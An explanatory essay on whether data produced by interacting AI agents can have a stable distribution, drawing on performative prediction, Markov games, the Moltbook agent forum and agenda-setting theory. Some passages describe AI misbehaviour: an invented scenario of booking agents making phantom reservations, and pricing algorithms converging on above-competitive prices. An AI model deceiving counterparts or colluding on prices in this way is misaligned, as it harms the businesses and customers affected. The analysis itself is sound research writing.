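# When AI agents produce the data they learn from: whether a stable data distribution can exist

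## How agents come to produce their own data

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it also does well on new ones. Most of its theory starts by assuming that a source outside the learner produces examples at random, and that each possible example has a fixed probability of appearing, whatever the learner does. These probabilities are the data distribution.

The picture fits poorly when many learners interact. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that observes an environment and acts in it over many steps. When thousands of agents post, reply, trade and retrain in a shared environment, much of what each agent observes is other agents' behavior. Theorists disagree on whether the data distribution of such a population can ever be stable. If it cannot, a test result from last month may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves today.

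### What a fixed source guarantees

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) states the field's default assumption, which is that developers train a model on a batch of examples and then deploy it on new data "drawn from the same distribution". Its example is a cat detector that someone trains on pictures of cats and dogs, builds into a cat door and never updates. Such data are exogenous, meaning that something outside the system fixes their distribution. Data are endogenous when the system's own behaviour produces their distribution. A distribution is stationary when the system's dynamics leave it unchanged from one step to the next.

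Assuming a fixed population lets a developer estimate a model's true error rate from a test set. With about 10,000 fresh examples, the measured error rate will lie within one percentage point of the true rate with roughly 95% confidence. A more cautious bound, valid for any sample size, requires about 15,000. If the population has changed since the examples were collected, no number of them supports a comparable statement about it.

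Some changes in the data have nothing to do with the model. For example, the season changes, but a shop's recommender still suggests Santa hats in January. Statisticians can correct for certain shifts by weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. This correction requires a sample of the new inputs and only works if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. It fails for anything that had no chance of appearing in the old data.

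Other changes are caused by the model itself, and the same repair does not work for them. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. The lender starts to approve loans based on footwear, applicants notice, and soon everybody wears Oxfords without being any better able to repay. Shoes no longer predict repayment, though the model relies on them to do so. The lender can collect new applications and fit a new model, but applicants will respond to the new lending rule too.

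The applicants may themselves be learning systems. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty using the Markov decision process, the standard notation for sequential decisions. In that notation, the probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s does not depend on the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Once other parties watch the policy and adapt to it, the probabilities do depend on it and become P_π(s′|s, a). Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity, and they call the resulting difference between performance on historical data and performance in use the train-test-deploy gap. In their invented opening scenario, restaurant-booking agents learn to make phantom reservations, the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked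 restaurants have empty tables all evening. Because the paper argues a position, it does not measure how large the gap usually is. The formal point does not depend on that measurement, since an agent scored against counterparts that never respond has been tested in a different environment from the one in which it will work.

### Three routes from output to input

Retraining is the most familiar way for a system to learn from its own output. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and they stay fixed until someone retrains the model. If the new training data includes material that the old model wrote or caused, the old model's behaviour influences the new weights. Zhang and colleagues describe this loop in predictive policing. A model sends patrols to districts with high forecast crime, the patrols discover more crime there, those discoveries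 go into the training data, and the next model sends even more patrols to the same streets. The loop repeats only when someone retrains the model, and whoever chooses the training data can interrupt it. Training successive generations of models on model output can lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

Memory and context can change an agent's output much faster, without changing its weights. A language model's output depends on both its weights and the text in its context window, which is the text it processes at one time. Adding another agent's message to that window can change the next output immediately. The effect lasts only while the text remains there, and it ends with the session unless the agent or the software around it saves something to a memory file for later sessions to load.

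The last way agents produce their own data is by changing the environment they share, which includes posts, the order in which a site ranks them, prices, and the links that determine who hears from whom. Even an agent with frozen weights and no memory will encounter different data tomorrow because of what agents did today. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a closed world in which fifty agents with assigned personas could reach each other only through three social-media platforms. Each agent had a queue of notifications and chose whether to reply, read, write to its own memory, or stop. Every action changed what other agents would later find. Over time, the network of contacts shrank into lasting pairs. An agent in such a pair gets much of its input from one partner, so the data distribution depends on who contacts whom as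 well as on how the messages are worded.

In a working system these routes feed each other. Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*, writing mostly from the telecoms company Nokia, sketch a case from network operations:

1. An agent retrieves a runbook (a written procedure) and applies it, and the change of configuration shifts the network's telemetry.
2. Engineers fine-tune an anomaly detector on the resulting records and put it into service.
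3. The detector's explanations change which documents a second agent cites when it looks for root causes.
4. Those citations enter the document store from which agents retrieve, and from which the next training set comes.

If quality then drops, each component may have changed, and each may have changed because of another. Darbari and colleagues write the loop as s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the current state of every component (document stores, models, policies) and a_t is what the system does in that state. The data distribution is then D(s_t), which varies with the state. They leave the form of F as an open problem, which is a serious gap because nearly every question about the loop's long-run behavior depends on F.

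### One forum, followed through

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a layout that mirrors Reddit's, where agents write posts in topic forums called submolts and other agents comment and cast upvotes, which add to a karma score. People can watch but can take part only through an AI, as *Agents in the Wild* (2026) notes. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) counted 2,852,409 agents, 1,772,183 posts and 12,125,773 comments on the site as of 3 March 2026.

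Far fewer agents were active at any one time. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 23 days of activity from the 100 largest submolts and found a peak of 12,029 active agents in a day. They also inspected OpenClaw, the open-source software that runs most of the site's agents, so we can follow a post step by step.

Suppose an agent posts a complaint about forgetting everything between sessions. Memory is one of the busiest topics on the site. The post is now part of the environment, where other agents can upvote it and agents browse what is trending. Later, the software wakes a second agent, as it does every 30 minutes to 4 hours, and builds a context window for it. In the agent that Dube and colleagues examined, this window holds about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any post is added. They include system instructions, tool descriptions,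 files that define the agent's identity, and its record of activity on the site. A typical post of 200 tokens then makes up less than 0.8% of the total. After the second agent replies, the software discards the session, and the agent keeps nothing from the feed unless it explicitly saves a note.

Dube and colleagues conclude that what looks like social learning on Moltbook may be better described as short-horizon conditioning on whatever is in the context window. The token count alone does not establish this, because it comes from one agent's configuration and a post can be a tiny fraction of the context yet still determine what the reply is about. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) partly support the conclusion in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, where they found strong inertia in individual agents and very little adaptation to the partners they talked with. Votes seem to influence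 agents more than partners do. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after one of their posts drew many upvotes, and that their later posts moved away from their stated personas.

The agent forgets, but the forum stores the reply, where a third agent can read it. Most of the information that lasts from one day to the next is kept in the shared environment.

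Moltbook offers less evidence for retraining than for the other routes. Dube and colleagues published their corpus of 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments under an open licence, so anyone who assembles training text can include it. Meta, which trains language models, acquired the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). But none of these studies shows that any model has trained on Moltbook text, so feedback through model weights remains only a possibility there.

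Much of what happens on the site also comes from outside the agent population. Owners write the identity files, and each time an agent wakes, its software fetches a fresh copy of Moltbook's instructions, which include to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of new posts. If the operators rewrote those instructions, content across the forum could change within a day. A researcher comparing the forum before and after would measure drift, which is any change in the distribution over time, even though the agents' interaction had not caused it. Distributional instability refers only to continuing change that the agents' own interaction causes. Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI* that every model of an agent population should include four features, one of which is distributional instability. To show distributional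 instability on a live site, researchers must first rule out the influence of owners and operators.

### Whether dependence means that nothing settles

Moltbook makes it hard to doubt that the data distribution depends on the agents' behaviour. This claim is often confused with two others, that the distribution never settles and that it can settle in several different places. Two very simple learners are enough to show that dependence implies neither.

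Two forecasters, A and B, each predict a number, starting at 0. Each then observes an outcome equal to 1 plus c times the other's last forecast, and uses that outcome as its next forecast. The constant c measures how strongly one forecaster's output affects the other's data.

| Value of c | Forecasts of both, from the start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | exogenous data, settled after one round |
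| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | approach 2 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternate for ever |
| 1.1 | 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.641 | grow without limit |

Only the data in the top row come from a source that the forecasters don't affect. With c = 0.5, the data are endogenous in every round, but the forecasts' distance from 2 halves each time, so they settle there. They would approach 2 from any starting values, so 2 is the only value where they can settle. Researchers in performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, look for general conditions under which feedback is weak enough for this to happen.

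A stationary state exists in both of the two lower rows. With c = −1, forecasters who both started at 0.5 would stay there. With c = 1.1, the stationary state is −10, and forecasters who both started exactly there would also stay. But a start at 0 is 10 units away, and that distance grows by 10% every round. Proving that a stationary state exists is therefore a much weaker result than proving that the system reaches it.

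Richer models also settle despite the feedback. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, study groups of users who divide their time among several services, while each service keeps updating its model on the users it has. The tastes within each group stay fixed, but the mix of groups using each service changes. If two groups are the same size and a service attracts 80% of one and 20% of the other, 80% of its data comes from the group it already serves well. An equilibrium is a state that the updates leave unchanged, and it is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it after a small disturbance. In every asymptotically stable equilibrium of their model, each group uses a single service.

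*Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) includes more sources of change than the earlier model. Its population reacts to an algorithm, its members influence each other, and outside causes shift it too. The paper proves that repeated retraining still converges to a steady state under suitable convexity conditions. Where the population and the algorithm have opposing aims, the proof also requires one side to react much faster than the other. The steady state can be undesirable. In the paper's simulations, retraining against an opposed population polarised it. Both models show that data can depend on the algorithm trained on them without changing forever. Neither model includes anything like a language-model agent, and whether the data on a forum such as Moltbook will settle remains an open question.

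Under a different rule, the forecasters can settle at more than one point, depending on where they start. Suppose each forecaster's outcome is 10 if the other's last forecast was above 5, and 0 otherwise. Two forecasters who start at 6 go to 10 and stay there, while two who start at 4 go to 0 and stay there. Dean and colleagues' model has the same property. With two groups and two interchangeable services, if one pairing of groups with services is stable, the reverse pairing is too. Trivedi and colleagues expect that adaptive agents will usually have several equilibria, and that people will fare much better in some than in others.

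Suppose A starts at 6 and B at 4 under the same rule. In the next round A forecasts 0 and B forecasts 10, and they swap values every round after that. A's forecasts never settle, but the pooled distribution of both forecasters is stationary after the start, because each round contains one 0 and one 10.

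## The view that no fixed data distribution exists

Anyone who claims that a population "never settles" has to specify which distribution they mean. When two forecasters swap values every round, for example, each one's data keep changing while the pooled data stay the same. Two position papers from 2026 make the strongest case against assuming a fixed distribution. Ng and colleagues argue from models of social influence, and Trivedi and colleagues from game theory. Both papers give good reasons to think that the data depend on the agents, but the stronger claim that no stationary distribution exists at all requires a further premise.

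### Messages, influence and a changing network

Ng and colleagues' framework, Multi-Agent Social Systems (MASS), describes a population by three components (f, g, G). The function f turns an agent's latent state, the internal condition behind its behaviour, into a message. The function g turns the messages an agent receives from its neighbours into a change in its state. G is the network that determines each agent's neighbours, and it also changes. The documentation for software based on the framework, knuckles-team's *Multi-Agent Social System (MASS)*, writes this change as G(t+1) = h(G(t), {m}), where {m} stands for the messages and h is the rewiring rule.

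An invented example with three agents shows how one step works. Each agent has a state between 0 and 1, which can represent its support for a proposal. A starts at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 1. B is linked to A and C, which are not linked to each other. Each agent's message is its state. A and B move halfway towards the average message they receive, while C moves a tenth of the way. The rewiring rule permanently cuts a link if the messages at its two ends differ by more than 0.5.

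1. The function f produces the messages 0, 0.4 and 1.
2. The function g moves A to 0.2, B to 0.45 and C to 0.94.
3. The rule h cuts the link between B and C, whose messages differed by 0.6.

In the second round, A and B receive only each other's messages, and both move to 0.325. C receives nothing and stays at 0.94. Nothing changes in later rounds.

Ng and colleagues want every such model to include four structural priors, which are assumptions about its form that a modeller makes in advance. Strategic heterogeneity means that agents have different roles and strategies, so an average can hide what matters. Network-constrained dependence means that an agent observes only its neighbours, not the whole population. Co-evolution means that activity and the network change each other. Distributional instability means that the data distribution changes. These priors contradict, in order, four assumptions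 that developers commonly make when they test one agent on one task: that agents are interchangeable, that agents are independent, that the process is stationary, and that the distribution is fixed.

The framework gives a formal proposition and a proof sketch for each prior, and Proposition 4 is the one for distributional instability. The strongest version of the view, "no stationary output distribution", comes from knuckles-team, whose software tracks drift by comparing the agents' states after each run with their states after the previous run. It uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Ng and colleagues applied the same measure to daily karma scores on Moltbook.

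In the three-agent case, the agents have different update rules and local links, and the network changes with their messages, yet the system settles after two rounds. The first three priors therefore do not imply the fourth, distributional instability. A modeller can assume instability, but then has to show that a particular platform fits the assumption. Deriving it from the other three priors requires a further premise about f, g or h.

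A stationary distribution can exist even when the distance between successive snapshots stays positive. The forecasters who alternate between 0 and 1 move a distance of 1 every round, but over a long record each value appears in half the rounds.

### One agent's environment is the other agents' behaviour

A Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. Trivedi and colleagues replace this model with a Markov game, in which several agents act and each has its own reward. The next state depends on all their actions, and the best policy for one agent depends on the others' policies. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

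With two agents, the transition rule is P(s′|s, a₁, a₂). The first agent chooses only a₁, so the probabilities it faces are an average over the second agent's choices:

P_{π₂}(s′|s, a₁) = Σ_{a₂} π₂(a₂|s) P(s′|s, a₁, a₂)

Suppose a booking agent gets its table unless the restaurant has overbooked. If the restaurant overbooks on 10% of evenings, the agent succeeds on 90%. If the restaurant then responds to the agent's phantom reservations by overbooking on 40% of evenings, the agent's success rate falls to 60%. The joint rule is the same and only the restaurant's policy has changed, but the environment now behaves differently from the agent's point of view.

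Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity, and their definition also covers shifts in the rewards. They measure the train-test-deploy gap for a policy π as J_train(π) − J_deploy(π). Both terms are expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. J_train uses the historical transition probabilities, and J_deploy uses those that arise once others have responded to π. If a table gives a reward of 1 and we look at a single evening, the booking agent's gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

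Both definitions compare the situation before a response with the situation after it, so a single shift counts as non-stationarity, even though the word suggests continuing movement. If the restaurant keeps overbooking on 40% of evenings, the booking agent faces a new but stationary distribution.

### How exploiting a pattern can destroy it

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that agents bring about such shifts by being good at their task. An agent finds a regularity in past data and exploits it, which gives others a reason to change the behaviour that produced the regularity. The paper calls this the self-undermining property. Formally, a family of policies with parameters θ has the property at a given θ if

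∇J_train(π_θ) · ∇J_deploy(π_θ) < 0,

which means that the parameter change that most improves the score on historical data makes the deployed score worse.

The proposition gives sufficient conditions for a change in θ to lower deployed performance, J_deploy. The other agents respond optimally to the policy, and their responses vary smoothly with θ. The change would improve deployed performance if the other agents' behavior stayed fixed, but their responses harm the deployed agent. The derivative of J_deploy is therefore the sum of a positive direct effect and a negative effect through those responses. The negative effect is larger if the other agents respond strongly enough.

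In the simplest case, a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily an agent exploits some pattern. Each unit of exploitation earned 1 in the past, so J_train = θ. Others respond with countermeasures of size θ, which reduce the earnings per unit to 1 − θ, so J_deploy = θ(1 − θ).

| Exploitation θ | Score on historical data | Score after others respond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
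| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When θ is above 0.5, raising it further improves the agent's score on historical data but reduces what the agent earns. A developer who optimises against that data would choose θ = 1, and the agent would earn nothing.

The proposition holds under its conditions, but it does not involve time. An agent that stays at θ = 0.8 meets countermeasures of 0.8 and earns 0.16 in every round, so its data are stationary even though its historical score is badly wrong. The claim that heavier exploitation makes a pattern disappear *faster* would need a model of how quickly others adapt, which the proposition lacks.

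The result also applies only when responses do harm. If people learn to phrase their requests in a way that an agent handles well, the data still depend on the agent, but people's response improves its performance.

Trivedi and colleagues write that such responses reach a deployed system through people, institutions and other algorithms. They cite work in which regular users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, and in which writers who saw automatic text suggestions used a narrower vocabulary. If developers then train the suggestion system on that text, its suggestions become narrower too. Institutions also adapt. Insurers that price car policies from monitored driving can change how customers drive, and universities rewrote their honour codes around plagiarism detectors. Algorithms retrain in response to each other, as competing pricing systems do.

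These cases are better evidence for dependence than for self-undermining or endless change. Self-undermining requires that responses harm the deployed system, but a navigation app works no worse when its users have forgotten the way. In the pricing studies that the paper cites, the algorithms, some built on language models, converged on prices above the competitive level, so customers were worse off but the prices did not keep changing.

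### The finite Markov chain objection

A Markov chain is a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If it has finitely many states and its rules never change, it always has at least one stationary distribution, which is a distribution over states that stays the same when the rules are applied. *The Limiting Distribution 3*, a University at Buffalo lecture slide, expresses this with a matrix P, in which each row lists the probabilities of moving from one state to every state, including itself. Every row sums to one, so P has a left eigenvector p with eigenvalue one, meaning that pP = p.

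This can be shown without eigenvectors. For any starting state, consider the share of the first T rounds that the chain is expected to spend in each state. Applying the rules once to these shares gives the expected shares for rounds 2 to T + 1. The two periods have all but one round in common, so no state's share can change by more than 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. Because there are finitely many states, the shares approach a limit along some sequence of increasing values of T, and the rules leave that limit unchanged.

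Data produced entirely by agents can have a stationary distribution. Suppose one of two topics dominates a forum each day. After a day on the first topic, the agents' replies move the forum to the second with probability 0.2. After a day on the second, they move it back with probability 0.1. The forum never stops switching, but if the first topic has probability 1/3 today, it also has probability 1/3 tomorrow, because the probability of leaving it (1/3 × 0.2) equals the probability of arriving at it (2/3 × 0.1).

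The objection also applies when the network changes. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so there are 2^1,225 possible networks of two-way links, an enormous but finite number. *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* (2023) studies a model in which agents meet at random and then decide whether to form a relationship. The network keeps changing, and the paper investigates when its stationary distribution can be written as a function of the utilities behind the agents' decisions. A co-evolving system can therefore have a stationary distribution, contrary to the strong claim.

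The formalism of Trivedi and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They note that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, whatever the state. If the agents adopt those policies and keep them, the states form a finite Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. In analyzing noisy adaptation, they use the stationary distribution of the noisy process directly. They do not claim that no such distribution exists. They describe equilibrium as "itself a moving target" and say their argument does not require society to reach one.

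An agent's state can keep changing while its probability distribution stays the same, even with infinitely many possible states. For example, an agent's opinion might be a number between 0 and 1. In each round, a fair coin decides which of two stubborn agents sends it a message. One always sends 0 and the other always sends 1, and the agent moves halfway towards the message it receives. Its opinion never settles. But if the opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the next round spreads half the probability evenly over the lower half of that range and the other half evenly over the upper half, so the distribution doesn't change.

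Under the theorem, a chain can still have several stationary distributions, and it can cycle forever without its round-by-round distribution approaching any of them. In any single run of a finite chain, the share of time spent in each state does eventually settle, but this may take far too long to matter. A language model with frozen weights and a limited context window has a finite number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 25,300 tokens can hold 10^126,500 different texts. Dube and colleagues found a window of about that size in the Moltbook agent they inspected. No forum will ever produce more than a tiny fraction of these texts. Broad measures, such as the share of posts on a topic, might settle much sooner, but that does not follow from the theorem.

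### Premises that would support the stronger claim

A stationary distribution may not exist when the state can grow without limit. Suppose an agent gains one upvote a day on average and never loses any. Its total karma has no stationary distribution, because the total eventually exceeds any fixed number. Its daily gain may still have one, if the probability of each gain stays the same from day to day, so the answer here depends on which quantity we measure.

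Rules that change over time can have the same effect with only two states. Suppose a forum's operators promote topic A for 1 day, topic B for 10 days, A for 100, B for 1,000, and so on. Topic A's share of all days so far is 9% after 11 days, 91% after 111 and 9% after 1,111. The share keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%, so it has no long-run value. But this would not count as distributional instability, because the swings come from the operators and not from the agents' interaction.

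Suppose the agents keep the schedule themselves, by counting the days so far and staying ten times longer each time. The cause is then internal, but the count is now part of the state and grows without limit. If agents retrain or rewrite their own instructions by a fixed procedure, we can likewise add the weights and instructions to the state, and the enlarged system has fixed rules. The same works for a changing membership if the population has a maximum size and newcomers arrive with fixed probabilities. So the finite-chain theorem applies if everything that changes the system lies inside it and its total storage is limited. Interaction alone can prevent a stable distribution from existing only if the state space has no such limit.

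Trivedi and colleagues come close to this premise when they give three reasons why a capable system could not simply predict how others will adapt. First, deploying capable systems at scale creates combinations of strategies that have no precedent in the data. Second, other parties can react to the prediction. Third, there are too many joint behaviours to model. The last two make prediction hard, but they do not stop a stationary distribution from existing, since a stationary process can still be far too complicated to learn. The first could stop it, if new strategies keep appearing and old ones do not return. They take this idea from research on open-ended systems, in which interacting parts keep generating novelty. It is a reasonable expectation for an economy in which companies keep releasing new models, but a much stronger assumption for a closed forum of agents with frozen weights.

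One can also aim for a weaker result and show that a particular equilibrium is unstable. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that delay can destabilise an equilibrium in a well-mixed population of identical agents with a fixed rule for revising their strategies. Suppose, for example, that an institution corrects 120% of any deviation from a target. If it acts on the current deviation, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and soon disappears. If it acts on the previous round's deviation, it keeps correcting in the same direction after the deviation has reversed, and the swings grow by about 10% a round. The paper then drops all three assumptions about the population in a simulation where agents differ, learn, and interact over a network. Each agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and radical agents risk punishment.

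A proof of this kind shows what causes the instability and under what conditions, so an engineer can check for them. It does not prove that no stationary distribution exists, because activity that oscillates within fixed limits can still have regular long-run frequencies, as with the alternating forecasters.

### What dependence alone supports

Most of the practical warning in both papers holds if the data distribution merely depends on the interaction, even if the claim that no distribution exists is dropped. An agent that performs well among one set of partners may perform badly among another, even if each population is stationary. Changing the network can change an agent's data while its own policy stays the same. Estimates of what a policy will earn can be too high when they are based on historical records, and the error grows as developers optimise harder against those records.

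Measurement after deployment can still work. In the example with countermeasures, the agent at θ = 0.8 scores 0.80 on historical data, and collecting more of the same data will never correct that figure. A short record of the deployed agent's earnings gives the right answer, 0.16, once the others have finished responding. Until then, the record describes only the period when it was collected.

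## The comparison with agenda-setting and the social construction of reality

A modeller who knows that the data depend on the agents still needs a rule for how one agent's output changes what the others do next. Ng and colleagues, whose MASS framework allows many update rules, want modellers to look to social theory for guidance. Two theories of human groups are obvious candidates because both describe people who produce what they later take in. Agenda-setting explains how topics become prominent, and the social construction of reality explains how people come to treat their own arrangements as facts.

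### How news coverage makes topics prominent

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), studied the 1968 US presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They interviewed 100 registered voters from five precincts who had not fully committed to a candidate, because campaign news was most likely to influence such voters. Each voter named the issues they considered key, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also collected political news from the nine outlets that supplied almost all of it in the town, and sorted the voters' answers and the coverage into the same 15 categories.

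Salience is how prominent a topic is in what a population sees and discusses. The salience of the main issues among voters had a correlation of 0.967 with their salience in major news items and 0.979 with their salience in minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The paper's breakdown of coverage lists only five issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, so each coefficient probably compares two very short lists.

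McCombs and Shaw proposed that salience passes from the media to the public. They borrowed the idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They also checked whether voters attended only to news about their preferred candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' lists of issues matched an outlet's whole coverage better than its coverage of their own side. The comparisons reuse the same 45 voters, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests.

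A correlation this high could arise without any influence from the news. Voters and journalists might respond to the same events, or outlets might print what their audiences already care about. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that they had not proved their hypothesis, but found both alternatives implausible. Most voters never see a candidate in person, so they learn of campaign events mainly through the media. Five of the nine outlets were national and had little reason to match Chapel Hill's interests. These arguments are reasonable, but only an experiment could show the direction of influence.

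### A randomised test

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and ran that experiment. In each trial, a group of two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two similar consecutive weeks and randomly chose one of them for publication. Public interest therefore could not explain a difference between the weeks.

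Over 35 trials, the articles raised the number of Twitter posts in the policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, they added 13,166 posts, or 62.7% of an average day's volume. Measured against the week's total, the increase was 10.4%.

News coverage can therefore cause public discussion, though the experiment does not rule out influence in the other direction. The effect fell to about zero by the sixth day, so a single increase in a topic's salience did not reinforce itself in these trials. But the researchers had mostly chosen weeks they expected to be quiet, so the result is weak evidence about topics that are already rapidly gaining attention.

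The articles moved the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles expressed. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate set of four experiments, run with a major outlet, that found large effects on readers' factual knowledge but almost none on their attitudes or policy preferences. Cohen's distinction holds up fairly well, at least in the short term. The distinction matters for a learner that predicts posts, because a change in what people discuss changes the learner's data even if nobody changes their mind.

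### Frames and networks of issues

Counting topics misses much of what coverage does. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field expanded from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes. This brought it closer to research on framing, which examines how a presentation emphasises some aspects of an issue over others. In 2011, Guo and McCombs added a network model of how issues and attributes are linked, which *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Across Media Systems and Regime Types* calls third-level agenda-setting.

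In terms of probability, the original agenda-setting theory concerns P(topic), work on attributes concerns P(attribute | topic), and the network model concerns which topics and attributes occur together. Any of these can change while another stays the same. Suppose memory is the subject of 20% of a forum's posts in both January and February. In January, 80% of those posts lament forgetting and 20% give technical advice, and in February the proportions are reversed. A researcher who counts only topics would see no change, even though a model trained on January's posts about memory would face very different posts in February.

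### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

Governments' agendas mostly stay still and occasionally jump. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and attribute it to limited attention. Communities of specialists handle most issues and can work on thousands at once. Their tendency to resist pressure for change is negative feedback. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers join in and redefine it, and attention attracts more attention. This is positive feedback, in which a modest change amplifies later ones.

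US crime policy in the late 1960s is one of their examples. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three trends was the primary cause. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes a similar cycle in the 1980s, which rising crime helped to start but which continued after the crime rate had stopped rising.

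Researchers see the same pattern in the statistics of agendas. In *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda*, Camargo, John and colleagues (2021) report that changes in an issue's importance usually follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Most changes are tiny, but very large ones occur much more often than they would under a normal distribution with the same variance.

Camargo and colleagues measure change in a whole agenda with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

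D(p_t | p_{t−1}) = Σ_i p_t(i) log₂ [p_t(i) / p_{t−1}(i)],

where p_t(i) is issue i's share of attention at time t. Suppose ten topics each have 10% of a forum's attention. In one case, a single topic jumps to 28% and the others fall to 8%. In another, five topics rise to 13.6% and five fall to 6.4%. Both cases move 18% of all attention between topics, so a simple index of total change cannot distinguish them. The divergence is 0.18 bits for the single jump and 0.10 bits for the scattered changes. It has an awkward property for agent forums, though. If a topic had no attention at all before, its earlier share is zero and the divergence is infinite, so researchers have to give unseen topics some small share in advance.

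When changes are heavy-tailed, a learner that assumes smooth drift will underestimate how often large jumps occur. Suppose a topic's share of posts moves up or down by 0.1 percentage points on most days, but each day has a 1% chance of a 10-point move instead. A 30-day record has a 74% chance of containing no jump. A learner that fits a normal distribution to such a record will estimate a standard deviation of 0.1 points and treat a 10-point jump as practically impossible. Years of data would raise the estimate to about 1 point, but the fitted distribution would still put the daily probability of a jump below one in 10²², far below the true 1%.

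Averaging over a long period helps when the data is stable but slows recovery after a jump. Ten days after a jump, a learner that uses the last 30 days of posts still gets two-thirds of its data from before the jump. A shorter period would speed recovery but make estimates noisier the rest of the time, so a developer who expects jumps would do better to watch for them and discard the older data when one occurs.

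All of this is compatible with a stationary distribution. In the example, the probabilities of small and large moves are the same every day. A jump does not prove that the distribution is unstable either, because its cause may lie outside the population. Camargo and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an outside event that took over many countries' agendas. A jump can also come from inside the population, which Baumgartner and colleagues compare to a pile of sand on which grains fall one at a time. Most of the resulting slides are small and a few are huge, although every grain is alike. An observer can therefore learn little about what set off a slide from its size.

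### How a convention becomes a fact

Agenda-setting concerns what a group attends to, while Berger and Luckmann (1966) explain where the group's world comes from. In *Society as a Human Product*, a selection from their book *The Social Construction of Reality*, they argue that people produce their social environment together, and that human biology does not explain the forms it takes. In their theory, people's activity first creates something outside themselves (externalisation). People then come to experience the product as an objective reality (objectivation) and absorb that reality into their own thinking (internalisation).

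Imagine a group of agents that handle fault reports in a data centre and share a file of notes.

1. **Externalisation.** One busy night, an agent postpones the reports with an amber label and writes in the file that amber reports wait until morning.
2. **Objectivation.** Its session ends, and the reason for the note is lost. Other agents find a rule in the file, follow it, and log each amber report as "not urgent".
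3. **Internalisation.** Later agents load the file and the log at the start of each session, and describe amber faults as minor. If developers train a new model on the log, the belief also enters its weights.

Suppose that 8 in every 100 amber faults need repair the same night. Once all the agents follow the rule, none of them checks, so the log shows no urgent cases. An agent that learns from the log will estimate the urgent share at 0%, and more nights of records will make it more confident in that estimate.

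*Peter Berger Quotations*, a collection of passages from the same book, defines reification as treating the products of human activity as if they were something else. A learner that reads the log as evidence about faults makes a statistical version of this mistake, because it treats endogenous data as exogenous. The log is equally consistent with amber faults being harmless and with agents never looking at them. To tell these apart, someone has to intervene, for example by checking a random sample of amber reports at night.

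### Who sets the agenda among agents

At the newspapers in the Chapel Hill study, editors decided what went on the front page, whereas on an agent forum the agents, the ranking algorithm and the operators all influence what becomes prominent.

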